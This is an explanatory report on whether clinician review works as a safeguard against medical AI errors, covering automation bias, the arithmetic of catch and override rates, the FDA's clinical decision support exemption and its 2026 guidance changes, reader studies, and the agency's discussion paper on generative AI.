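# Clinician Review as a Safeguard for Medical AI: What the Rules Require and What the Evidence Shows

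## What is clinician review of medical AI meant to prevent?

Clinician review means having a doctor, nurse or other health professional check a medical AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The aim is to keep the software's mistakes from reaching patients, such as a missed brain bleed, a melanoma labelled harmless, or a dangerous prescription that triggered no alert. US and EU law both rely on this check. US law excludes some software from medical device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), partly because a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Review is worthwhile only if clinicians catch a fair share of the software's errors without adding too many of their own.

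### What the software produces

Medical AI produces several kinds of output for clinicians to check. One common kind is a score. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, gives a probability of bleeding inside the skull, and highlights the suspect regions. Other software raises an alarm, for example when a hospital patient's records suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Detection software marks features on an image, and the FDA's guidance on testing it, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), gives the examples of clusters of calcium specks on a mammogram and polyps on a CT scan of the colon. Some products go as far as giving a diagnosis. Language models now draft text, such as a radiology report, for a clinician to correct and sign.

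The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use for billing, sorts software by how much of the interpreting it does. Under the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, software is "assistive" if it supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician, "augmentative" if it derives a new measurement or score, and "autonomous" if it reaches a clinical interpretation without a physician's involvement. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) gave examples when the scheme was new: marks on a breast image (assistive), an estimate of blood flow through the coronary arteries (augmentative), and an eye examination for diabetic damage to the retina (autonomous). The AMA's panel tightened the definitions in May 2026, effective January 1, 2027, according to the AMA's *How CPT® codes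 pave the path for AI in clinical practice*.

In the strict sense, an autonomous device is one whose result people act on without a clinician reviewing that case first. The AMA's scheme uses "autonomous" more broadly, for three levels of software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a physician must accept or reject, so it is not autonomous in the strict sense. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless a physician uses a reasonable opportunity to stop it. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and a physician monitors the results, typically over many interventions.

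### Where the clinician comes in

Clinicians can work with the same software in quite different ways, and the arrangement largely decides which errors they have any chance of catching.

In the most cautious arrangement, the clinician reads the case unaided and reaches a view before seeing the AI's output. Radiologists call this second-reader use. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, a 2024 overview, reports that many approved products work this way. This arrangement takes time because the clinician goes over the case twice.

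In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the software's output from the start. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a 2023 guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than using the software as a second reader, but performance was slightly poorer. In a more radical version, the radiologist looks only at the spots the software has marked. That could save a lot of work, but the radiologist would not look at a tumour the software had missed.

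Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans but leaves the reading to them. Under the federal regulation for these products, as published by FindLaw, the software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting. It does not mark the image or remove any case from the queue. If it misses a stroke, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than ideal.

AI can also take one of the two seats in double reading, the practice in many breast-screening programmes of having two readers judge each mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, a step known as arbitration. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of thirteen publications, found studies that used AI as an independent second reader, studies that used it to decide how many people should read a given mammogram, and studies where it merely annotated the image.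 (Screening researchers thus use "second reader" for something other than the sequence described above.)

Lastly, the AI may act alone. With the diabetic eye examination, the software reports its finding and no physician has to interpret the pictures.

### Automation bias

People who work with a usually helpful machine tend to stop checking it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestion. It separates two kinds of resulting error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the software labels a melanoma benign and the dermatologist sends the patient home. An omission error is failing to act because no prompt came, as when the prescribing system gives no warning about a dangerous drug combination and the doctor, who has come to count on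 warnings, does not check the combination.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. More troubling, when the software failed to show an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without decision support, and most of the errors they missed were serious. Participants apparently took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

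This happens partly because clinicians who accept a system's guidance stop looking for evidence that would confirm or contradict it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift, all of which are common in hospital work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred at a rate of only about 7%.

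### Measuring a test

Three statistics are common in this field. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts or positive results that are correct.

Suppose a sepsis alarm covers 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80%, it sounds for 40 of the 50. With a specificity of 90%, it sounds falsely for 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the 135 alarms are right, a positive predictive value of about 30%. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, an alarm with the same sensitivity and specificity would sound correctly 8 times and falsely 99 times, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

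In this example, a clinician who checks every alarm can dismiss the 95 false ones, but the 10 septic patients the software missed will be found only if someone also examines patients it did not flag.

### The arithmetic of the safeguard

A short formula captures what review adds and what it costs. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's recommendation is wrong. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the clinician notices and corrects, and *o* the wrongful override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the clinician replaces with a wrong decision. The error that remains after review is

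*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

The first term represents the AI's errors that the clinician misses, and the second represents errors that the clinician introduces. Gaube and colleagues also note that overseers can fail to detect wrong outputs and that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 100 wrong. The clinician corrects 40 of these, leaving 60, but wrongly overrides 18 of the 900 correct recommendations. The total is 78 errors, or 7.8%, which is better than the AI's own 10%. If the clinician wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations instead, that adds 45 errors rather than 18, and the total is 105, or 10.5%, which is worse than following the AI every time.

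Review lowers the error rate only when the clinician corrects more errors than they create, or *a·c* > (1 − *a*)·*o*. For example, if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases (*a*) and the clinician catches 40% of those errors (*c*), review lowers the error rate only if the clinician wrongly overrides less than about 4.4% of the AI's correct outputs (*o*). These figures are illustrative and do not come from any study.

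| AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors per 1,000 cases, AI alone | Errors per 1,000 cases, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 100 | 78 |
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 100 | 105 |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 20 | about 32 |

The clinician in the last row is as good at checking as the one in the top row, but the AI is better, so there are fewer errors to catch and many more correct recommendations to override by mistake. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, this clinician would add more errors than they remove unless they kept wrongful overrides to about 0.8%. Their catch rate would probably also fall below 40%, because people check a reliable system less carefully.

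A clinician who becomes more suspicious of AI advice will usually catch more errors but also wrongly override more good advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the detection of bad outputs as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how an observer tells a real signal from noise. In those terms, a caught error is a hit and a wrongful override is a false alarm, and lowering the bar for calling something an error tends to increase both. Review improves when the clinician gets better at telling good advice from bad.

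The formula counts every error as equal, although missing a cancer is usually much worse than calling a healthy woman back for a second scan. A reviewer who adds errors overall might still be worth having if most of those errors are mild. The formula also compares review only with the AI alone, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software will want to know how its clinicians do without it. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for cases where human and AI together outperform either one alone, and they rank it as the most demanding form of effective oversight.

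### Why regulators find it attractive

A regulator cannot foresee every patient on whom a product will be used, but the clinician is already present, is licensed, knows the patient and can be held responsible.

A health professional's licence means that a public body has already vetted their competence. FDA guidance defines a health care professional for this purpose as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as physicians. Under the same guidance, professionals should weigh a recommendation along with other facts they know, which is probably the strongest part of the case for review. For example, a patient may mention an allergy at the bedside that isn't in the record, and the software can't account for it, however accurate it is on the recorded data.

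Clinician review is also meant to keep a human responsible for decisions, but this benefit is less straightforward. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, under which people can trace a system's behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A clinician who signs off on each decision may meet this condition, but a signature doesn't guarantee either understanding or influence. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. The clinician can then be blamed for harm, but the patient is no safer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, sets a tougher standard. The EDPS (2025) considers oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

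### What the check presupposes

To meet that standard, a clinician needs information to judge the AI's output by. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can look at the scan, but a doctor who receives only a risk score, without being told which data went into it or what was missing, can only trust or ignore it.

The clinician also needs time. The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user lacks enough time to consider other information. This makes clinician review hardest in emergencies, where a wrong recommendation can do harm fastest.

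The clinician's judgement also has to be independent of the AI's output to count as a second opinion. Some screening studies are designed this way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's conclusions. A panel of senior readers looked again only when the first readers had decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged. The panel saw the regions the software had marked, so its members were judging the AI's suggestion as well as the mammogram.

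## When does US law exempt software because a clinician can check it?

A clinician's ability to check software can help determine whether US law treats it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, established this rule by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's prevention, diagnosis or treatment. CDS that meets four criteria is not legally a device, and the FDA calls it non-device CDS.

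A device may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale, while non-device CDS is outside the agency's jurisdiction. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), developers have to assess for themselves whether their products are devices.

The test applies to each function of a product separately. If a hospital system combines an exempt drug-interaction checker with a regulated image analyser, the FDA cannot regulate the checker as a device, but it may consider how the checker affects the safety of the image analyser.

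### The four criteria

Under the statute, as published in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the exemption covers a software function only if all four of these hold:

1. It is not meant to take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from sensors and similar equipment.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
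3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, so that the professional is not expected to rely primarily on them.

The Act's general definition of a device covers software used to diagnose or treat disease. The exemption excludes such software from that definition only if it meets every criterion.

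Criterion 1 excludes software that analyses medical images, which is most of what people picture as medical AI. The FDA counts CT scans, X-rays, pathology slides and photographs of skin as medical images, along with any picture taken for another reason that software analyses for a medical purpose. This is a little odd if the exemption exists because a clinician can check the output, since software that reads scans can't qualify however easily a radiologist could check it. Exempt software may still use what a radiologist has written about a scan.

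Sensor data are harder to classify. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyzes them fails Criterion 1. The FDA treats software that uses a lung patient's average daily step count as exempt, but software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a device. National Law Review criticizes the guidance for doing little to identify where between these extremes a pattern begins.

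The FDA reads Criterion 2 as covering the kind of information clinicians share with each other or with patients when making a decision. Criterion 3 excludes software for patients and their carers, such as a calculator that tells a person with diabetes how much insulin to take. The agency also reads Criterion 3 as excluding software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement, a reading that has caused much of the argument described below.

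### What the clinician should be told

Criterion 4 makes the clinician's check a legal condition. The FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure to satisfy it.

The first is the product's purpose, including which professionals should use it and for which patients. The FDA also says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

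The maker should also identify the medical information that the software needs as input and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.

The maker should also describe how it developed and tested the algorithm. It should summarise the general approach, such as a pooled analysis of clinical studies, a panel of experts or a machine-learning model, and describe the underlying data well enough for clinicians to judge whether they represent their own patients. It should also report the results of validation studies and identify any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or variable.

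Finally, the output should show what information the software has about the particular patient and what is missing or unreliable. If a kidney test is missing from the record, or a value looks corrupted, the clinician should see that alongside the recommendation.

Only this last disclosure has to appear in the output. The other three can go in the labelling, so a maker could follow the recommendations with a document that a busy doctor reads once or never. The FDA also advises makers to put the details most relevant to the decision first and to avoid information overload, and says some may need to test usability. All of this is advice, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the statute.

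Two of the FDA's examples show how much can depend on disclosure. The first describes software that meets Criterion 4. It uses a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It follows published practice guidelines and shows the clinician which ones, how the patient matches their criteria, and whether any expected information was missing. The clinician has the time and training to understand the guidelines.

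In the other, software lists follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It uses her medical record, including the written mammography report, so it meets Criterion 1. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA still treats the software as a device because the clinician can't tell which information it takes from the record or the report, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The clinician also isn't told whether the development and validation data were independent, or how breast density and ethnicity were distributed in them.

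Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies qualifies for the exemption if it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. Software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device if it does not provide this information. In these examples, the exemption does not depend on which ranking is more accurate, so a well-documented tool could be exempt even if it is less accurate than a poorly documented tool that is regulated as a device.

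### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 guidance

The FDA has changed its reading of the statute more than once. Its final guidance of September 2022 interpreted the exemption much more narrowly than the 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, so several kinds of software that had seemed exempt no longer were. The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, without a formal comment period, and a corrected one on January 29. Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but it kept most of the earlier approach.

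The biggest practical change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, the FDA held that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment rather than a list of options. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. Critics replied that sometimes only one option is right, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that developers seemed to need a list even then. Adding inferior treatments to the list would satisfy the rule but would be unlikely to make patients safer.

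The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, meaning the agency does not intend to enforce requirements that still legally apply. The FDA has not changed its reading of Criterion 3, so this software is still legally a device, and the agency could resume enforcement without a new act of Congress.

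The guidance also doesn't explain how to decide that only one option is clinically appropriate, a gap that Covington and National Law Review both note. If the software recommends the wrong antibiotic, its recommendation isn't appropriate at all, so the condition can't sensibly apply to each output. It probably has to apply to the type of decision the software is for, but the FDA doesn't say so.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores. In its 2022 guidance, it treated a probability or score for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed Criterion 3. The 2026 version drops that statement and lists some risk predictors as examples of enforcement discretion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) cautions that this does not make scoring permissible in every case.

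The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. In 2022 it used automation bias and time pressure to argue that some software directs a clinician instead of making a recommendation. It now treats them as reasons to doubt that the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA also removed its claim that a single answer makes automation bias more likely, but offered no new evidence against it.

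For urgent decisions, the move changed the legal reasoning more than the result. The 2022 guidance already said that time-sensitive software fails Criterion 4, so the FDA was mostly removing Criterion 3 as a second ground for the same exclusion. The January 6 release still included a statement that time-critical software fails Criterion 3, which National Law Review pointed out two days later and suspected was an oversight. The January 29 correction deleted the remaining references to time-critical decisions from that part of the guidance.

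### Small changes that make software a device

The 2026 guidance pairs examples of software that the FDA will leave alone, under its enforcement discretion, with slightly different versions that it will regulate. The first group is in the left-hand column below.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
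| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report summary and diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
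| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

The two cardiovascular examples have the same functionality, and the only stated difference is how soon the predicted event would happen. A doctor told that a patient has a high long-term risk can look over the inputs, order more tests and discuss treatment at the next appointment. If the software predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, the doctor has to decide quickly whether to act.

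The FDA draws its line according to how urgent the decision is, without allowing for how long a clinician needs to check the basis for a recommendation. A doctor could review a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test in a minute or two, even in an emergency. Properly checking a treatment recommendation drawn from dozens of studies might take an hour, which a clinic may not have even when nothing is urgent.

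Software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or stroke and alert a professional is clearly a device. The FDA says it fails Criterion 3 or 4 because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. It makes sense to keep the FDA's device requirements where a clinician has little chance to review the basis of a warning.

### An exemption based on intention

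Criterion 4 depends on whether the software is meant to enable independent review, not on whether clinicians actually do the review. If a hospital's doctors always chose the first treatment on the kidney-disease list and never opened the guidelines behind it, the software would probably still qualify, because its maker designed it for review and supplied what a reviewer needs.

The recommended disclosures include validation results, which give a clinician some idea of how often the software is wrong. But they don't include measurements of how often clinicians catch its errors or wrongly override its correct output. A maker can therefore qualify for the exemption without showing that clinician review helps. Usability testing might show that doctors understand the screen without showing that they would notice a mistake on it.

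Criterion 4 is also poorly suited to omission errors, because it concerns the basis of the recommendations the software presents. When a prescribing system gives no warning, the clinician has no recommendation to review. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings as non-device CDS if they meet Criterion 4, and the 2017 prescribing experiment described earlier showed how harmful a missing alert can be. Telling the clinician about missing data helps if the software failed for lack of data, but not if it had the data and got the answer wrong.

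The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the finding and its evidence in a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment. The factors to weigh include the likelihood and severity of harm and whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. This review comes closer to considering what happens in a clinic, but the government has to identify a danger, and the maker doesn't have to show beforehand that the clinician's check works.

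### Objections to the FDA's reading

Industry lawyers' main objection to the 2022 guidance was that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. King & Spalding's *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) made this complaint about Criterion 3, as did the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson, who told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the agency was "adding words not found in the statute". The critics had a good case on the text alone, because the statute refers to recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, with no exception for urgent ones.

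The FDA's position is stronger now that it relies on Criterion 4. A professional who has no time to examine the basis of a recommendation can't easily review it independently, so time pressure bears directly on the statute's wording. But Congress also listed a reasonable opportunity for review among the factors for bringing exempt software back under regulation, and it attached a formal procedure with public comment. Critics could argue that Congress meant the FDA to use that procedure to deal with unsafe urgent software case by case. I find the FDA's reading more natural, because it seems odd to exempt software that no one has time to check when the exemption depends on checking, but the text allows both readings.

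Jeffrey Senger, a former acting chief counsel at the FDA, raised a broader objection, telling RAPS that all decision support is automation, so if automation bias is a problem, all decision support is a problem. The FDA can answer that the bias comes in degrees and that the agency considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision. But Senger's point also weakens the case for the exemption. If clinicians tend to over-rely on software even when they have time, giving them the means to review it is a weaker protection than Congress assumed.

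The FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 paper from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, and that physicians make critical, time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice. The prescribing experiment also found automation bias in clinical software, so the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on that paper. The narrower claim that urgency makes the bias worse needs better support, but the FDA has kept the same citation since 2022.

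Cooley is right that urgent decisions are routine for some clinicians, but an emergency doctor who is very good at judging a patient quickly may still have no time to examine how an algorithm reached its answer. Experience with urgent decisions is relevant here if it also helps doctors spot bad software advice, and neither the FDA nor Cooley offers evidence on whether it does.

The FDA has not defined "time-critical", which is a more practical problem because developers have to guess which example their product most resembles. Covington notes that the FDA left this question open in 2022 and again in 2026. The 24-hour cardiovascular example gives a hint, but other examples don't fit a simple cut-off. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests intravenous fluids can be exempt. Software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict a hospital stay for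 heart failure is a device, partly because the FDA considers that decision time-critical. Antibiotic advice is under enforcement discretion, although a doctor treating a severe infection may need it within the hour.

### What counts as the basis of a recommendation?

When software applies a published guideline, the basis for its recommendation is fairly clear. The clinician can read the guideline, compare it with the patient's record and work out the recommendation by hand, which can reveal whether the software misapplied a rule.

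A large machine-learning model's reasoning is harder to retrace. Its answer comes from calculations over millions or billions of learned numbers, and listing them wouldn't help a doctor understand the answer. The FDA doesn't exclude such models from the exemption. It includes AI techniques among the approaches that a maker might summarise, and it expects an adequate plain-language explanation however complex or proprietary the software is. The 2022 guidance recommended summarising the "logic or methods" behind the recommendations, while the 2026 version recommends summarising the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. According to National Law Review, this gives developers more ways to satisfy Criterion 4.

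A general description, however, mainly helps a clinician decide whether to trust the product. Even if a model was right for 90% of similar patients in a validation study, the clinician needs information specific to the current case to judge whether the model is wrong this time. The FDA seems to recognise this, since one reason it gave for failing the mammogram software was that the clinician couldn't see the key variables behind the recommendation. Developers can list the influential variables for an opaque model, but the list is usually an approximation made by a separate method, and whether such explanations help clinicians catch errors has to be tested in experiments.

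On a more generous reading of "basis", a language model that recommends a drug and cites the relevant guideline has given one, because the doctor can look up the guideline and see whether it supports the drug. A doctor can similarly check a colleague's advice against the patient's notes and the medical literature without knowing how the colleague reached it. Checking the cited source may be the most useful check available, but the stated reasons may have had little to do with how the model arrived at the recommendation. A doctor who confirms that the guideline exists could still miss that the model didn't account for the patient's kidney failure.

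The FDA limits the problem by requiring "well-understood and accepted sources," which keeps exempt software close to established medicine. If the cardiovascular predictor also used genetic data whose relevance hasn't been established, for example, it would be a device that the FDA oversees. This requirement also makes the exemption hardest to meet for software that finds something doctors don't already know, even if the software is accurate.

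Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for not addressing how newer generative products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. But a chatbot's maker must first work out whether its product is a device, which still means deciding what a doctor would need to see to review the chatbot's advice.

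## What role does the FDA give clinicians in the AI devices it reviews?

When software does count as a device, the FDA considers the clinician's role through the maker's statement of intended use, which describes what the product is for, which patients it is meant for and who will use it. Makers of medical AI often call their product an "aid" and add that it does not replace a clinician's own reading. The wording of the statement largely determines what the maker has to prove. The maker has to show that the product helps radiologists if it is meant to assist them, or that its own answers are good enough if it works alone.

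Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The maker must file a new notification for a major change of intended use, such as removing the clinician. The intended use statement binds only the maker. The FDA regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to the states and the professions, so a radiologist who accepts every mark the software makes without checking it breaks no FDA rule.

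### Detection, diagnosis and triage

Federal regulations sort much of the AI software for radiology by what it does and what it leaves to the clinician.

| Category | What the software does | What the clinician still does | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Reads the whole image and decides what each mark means | Reader study |
| Diagnosis | Characterises a lesion, for example with a score for suspicion of cancer | Makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment | Reader study |
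| Detection and diagnosis | Finds and characterises lesions or fractures | Reviews the whole image, along with the patient's history | Reader study |
| Triage | Notifies clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting | Reads every scan as usual | The software's own accuracy and speed |

Triage software usually needs no reader study because it isn't supposed to affect how anyone interprets a scan. But a radiologist who knows that the software did not flag a scan may read it less carefully, and a test of the software alone can't detect that.

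### What a reader study measures

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the AI. The cases are usually old ones whose true diagnosis is known from a biopsy, later scans or an expert panel. In a common design, every reader reads every case twice, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. In another, which suits second-reader products, the reader gives an opinion before and after seeing the AI's output.

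Readers typically rate how suspicious each case looks, and analysts summarise the ratings as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen case with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If readers' average AUC is convincingly higher with the AI, the maker has good evidence that the product helps them.

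A reader study is a serious test of how clinicians perform with the software, which can't be inferred from the software's accuracy alone. But the clinicians in the study know that no patient depends on their answers, and they haven't spent months getting used to a product that is nearly always right. The cases also usually include far more disease than a clinic would see. The results could therefore overstate how well clinicians catch errors in daily use.

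### How an average gain can hide failures

Suppose readers judge 1,000 cases both with and without an AI's help, and the AI is right in 900 of them.

| | Cases | Readers correct without AI | Readers correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 738 (82%) | 792 (88%) |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 62 (62%) | 40 (40%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 832 (83.2%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.2 percentage points, so the product helps on average. But in the cases where the AI is wrong, which clinician review is supposed to catch, the AI led readers to abandon correct answers, and accuracy drops from 62% to 40%.

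More generally, let *a* be the AI's error rate, *g* the readers' gain in accuracy when it is right and *l* their loss when it is wrong. The change in overall accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*g* − *a·l*

If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, readers' average performance still improves as long as they lose less than nine points on those cases for every point they gain on the rest. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, the limit is 49 points. The more accurate the AI, the more readers' ability to catch its errors can decline without lowering the average.

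The comparison with unaided readers also leaves out the AI alone, which got 900 cases right in this example. Readers with the AI did better than readers without it but worse than the AI alone. They had a catch rate of 40% and a wrongful override rate of 12%, so their review added more errors than it removed. A product can therefore pass this comparison as an aid to clinicians even when the clinicians are a poor safeguard against its mistakes.

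Makers usually have the data for a better analysis, since they know the true answer and the AI's output for every case. Splitting the results by whether the AI was right would give both rates, but a study may contain too few AI errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If an AI errs on 10% of 200 cases, the study contains only 20 errors, and a catch rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Adding readers helps only partly, because they would all be judging the same 20 errors. Makers could add cases that the AI is known to get wrong, and analyse them separately so that they don't distort the average.

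### Judging the human and the AI together

The FDA has accepted for years that the software's own accuracy isn't enough. In 2021, it and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" rather than the model in isolation. Team performance is the right thing to measure, but the principles aren't binding, and a team's average score has the weakness just described.

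In January 2025 the FDA issued a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It covers what a maker should submit and how it should manage the product over its life. It has appendices on transparency, performance validation and usability, and an example of a model card, which is a short summary of how a model was built and tested. The agency proposed these recommendations for comment, and they aren't in force. In September 2026 Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not changed how it regulates AI tools that count as medical devices.

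In usability testing, the maker watches whether typical users can carry out critical tasks with the product without dangerous mistakes, such as entering a dose in the wrong field. Unless the maker deliberately includes wrong answers from the product, this doesn't test whether clinicians would catch them.

### The 2026 discussion paper

The image categories depend on a product having a fixed task. A language model can answer a general question, then recommend a drug, then place an order within one conversation. The FDA's earlier effort on AI began with a 2019 discussion paper, mainly about how to handle software that changes after it goes on sale. Its discussion paper on generative AI, published on August 18, 2026, gives much more weight to how independently the software acts.

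The FDA's paper is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The agency's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper proposes no policy change and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away.

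The central idea is a grid that classifies functions by how independently they act and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

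*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers through FDA review, reports the agency's examples. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive, while urging someone to seek emergency care directs action. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advising a patient on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department carries a lot, even though both only provide information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

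Lenz compares the grid with the standard method of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. But less oversight makes harm more likely only if supervisors correct more errors than they introduce, and a maker can describe its product as supervised without having measured how many errors supervisors correct or introduce.

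The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an output, and it raises a similar question about generalists using tools in a specialist's field. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency notes this appears consistent with Criterion 4, the independent-review condition for exempt decision support. The FDA's question differs in one welcome way, because it concerns whether the person reading the output knows enough to question it, while Criterion 4 mostly concerns what the maker discloses.

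### Why "talk to your doctor" doesn't help

The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may become more directive as it gets more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the output less directive.

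A patient can act on an app's advice before any clinician reviews it, even if the app tells her to talk to her doctor. Suppose an app tells a patient with diabetes that, based on her readings, she needs four more units of insulin tonight and should talk to her doctor. The disclaimer doesn't make the advice any less specific, and if her next appointment is in three weeks, she will probably act on it long before a doctor hears of it.

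The same reasoning raises doubts about the older wording, "Not intended to replace a clinician's review." That is also a sentence attached to an output, and it doesn't make a radiologist look any harder at the scan. It has better support, since a radiologist does receive the image and the maker usually has to show that readers do better with the device. Still, if the FDA means to judge patient apps by what their outputs lead people to do, it could reasonably judge "aids" for doctors the same way.

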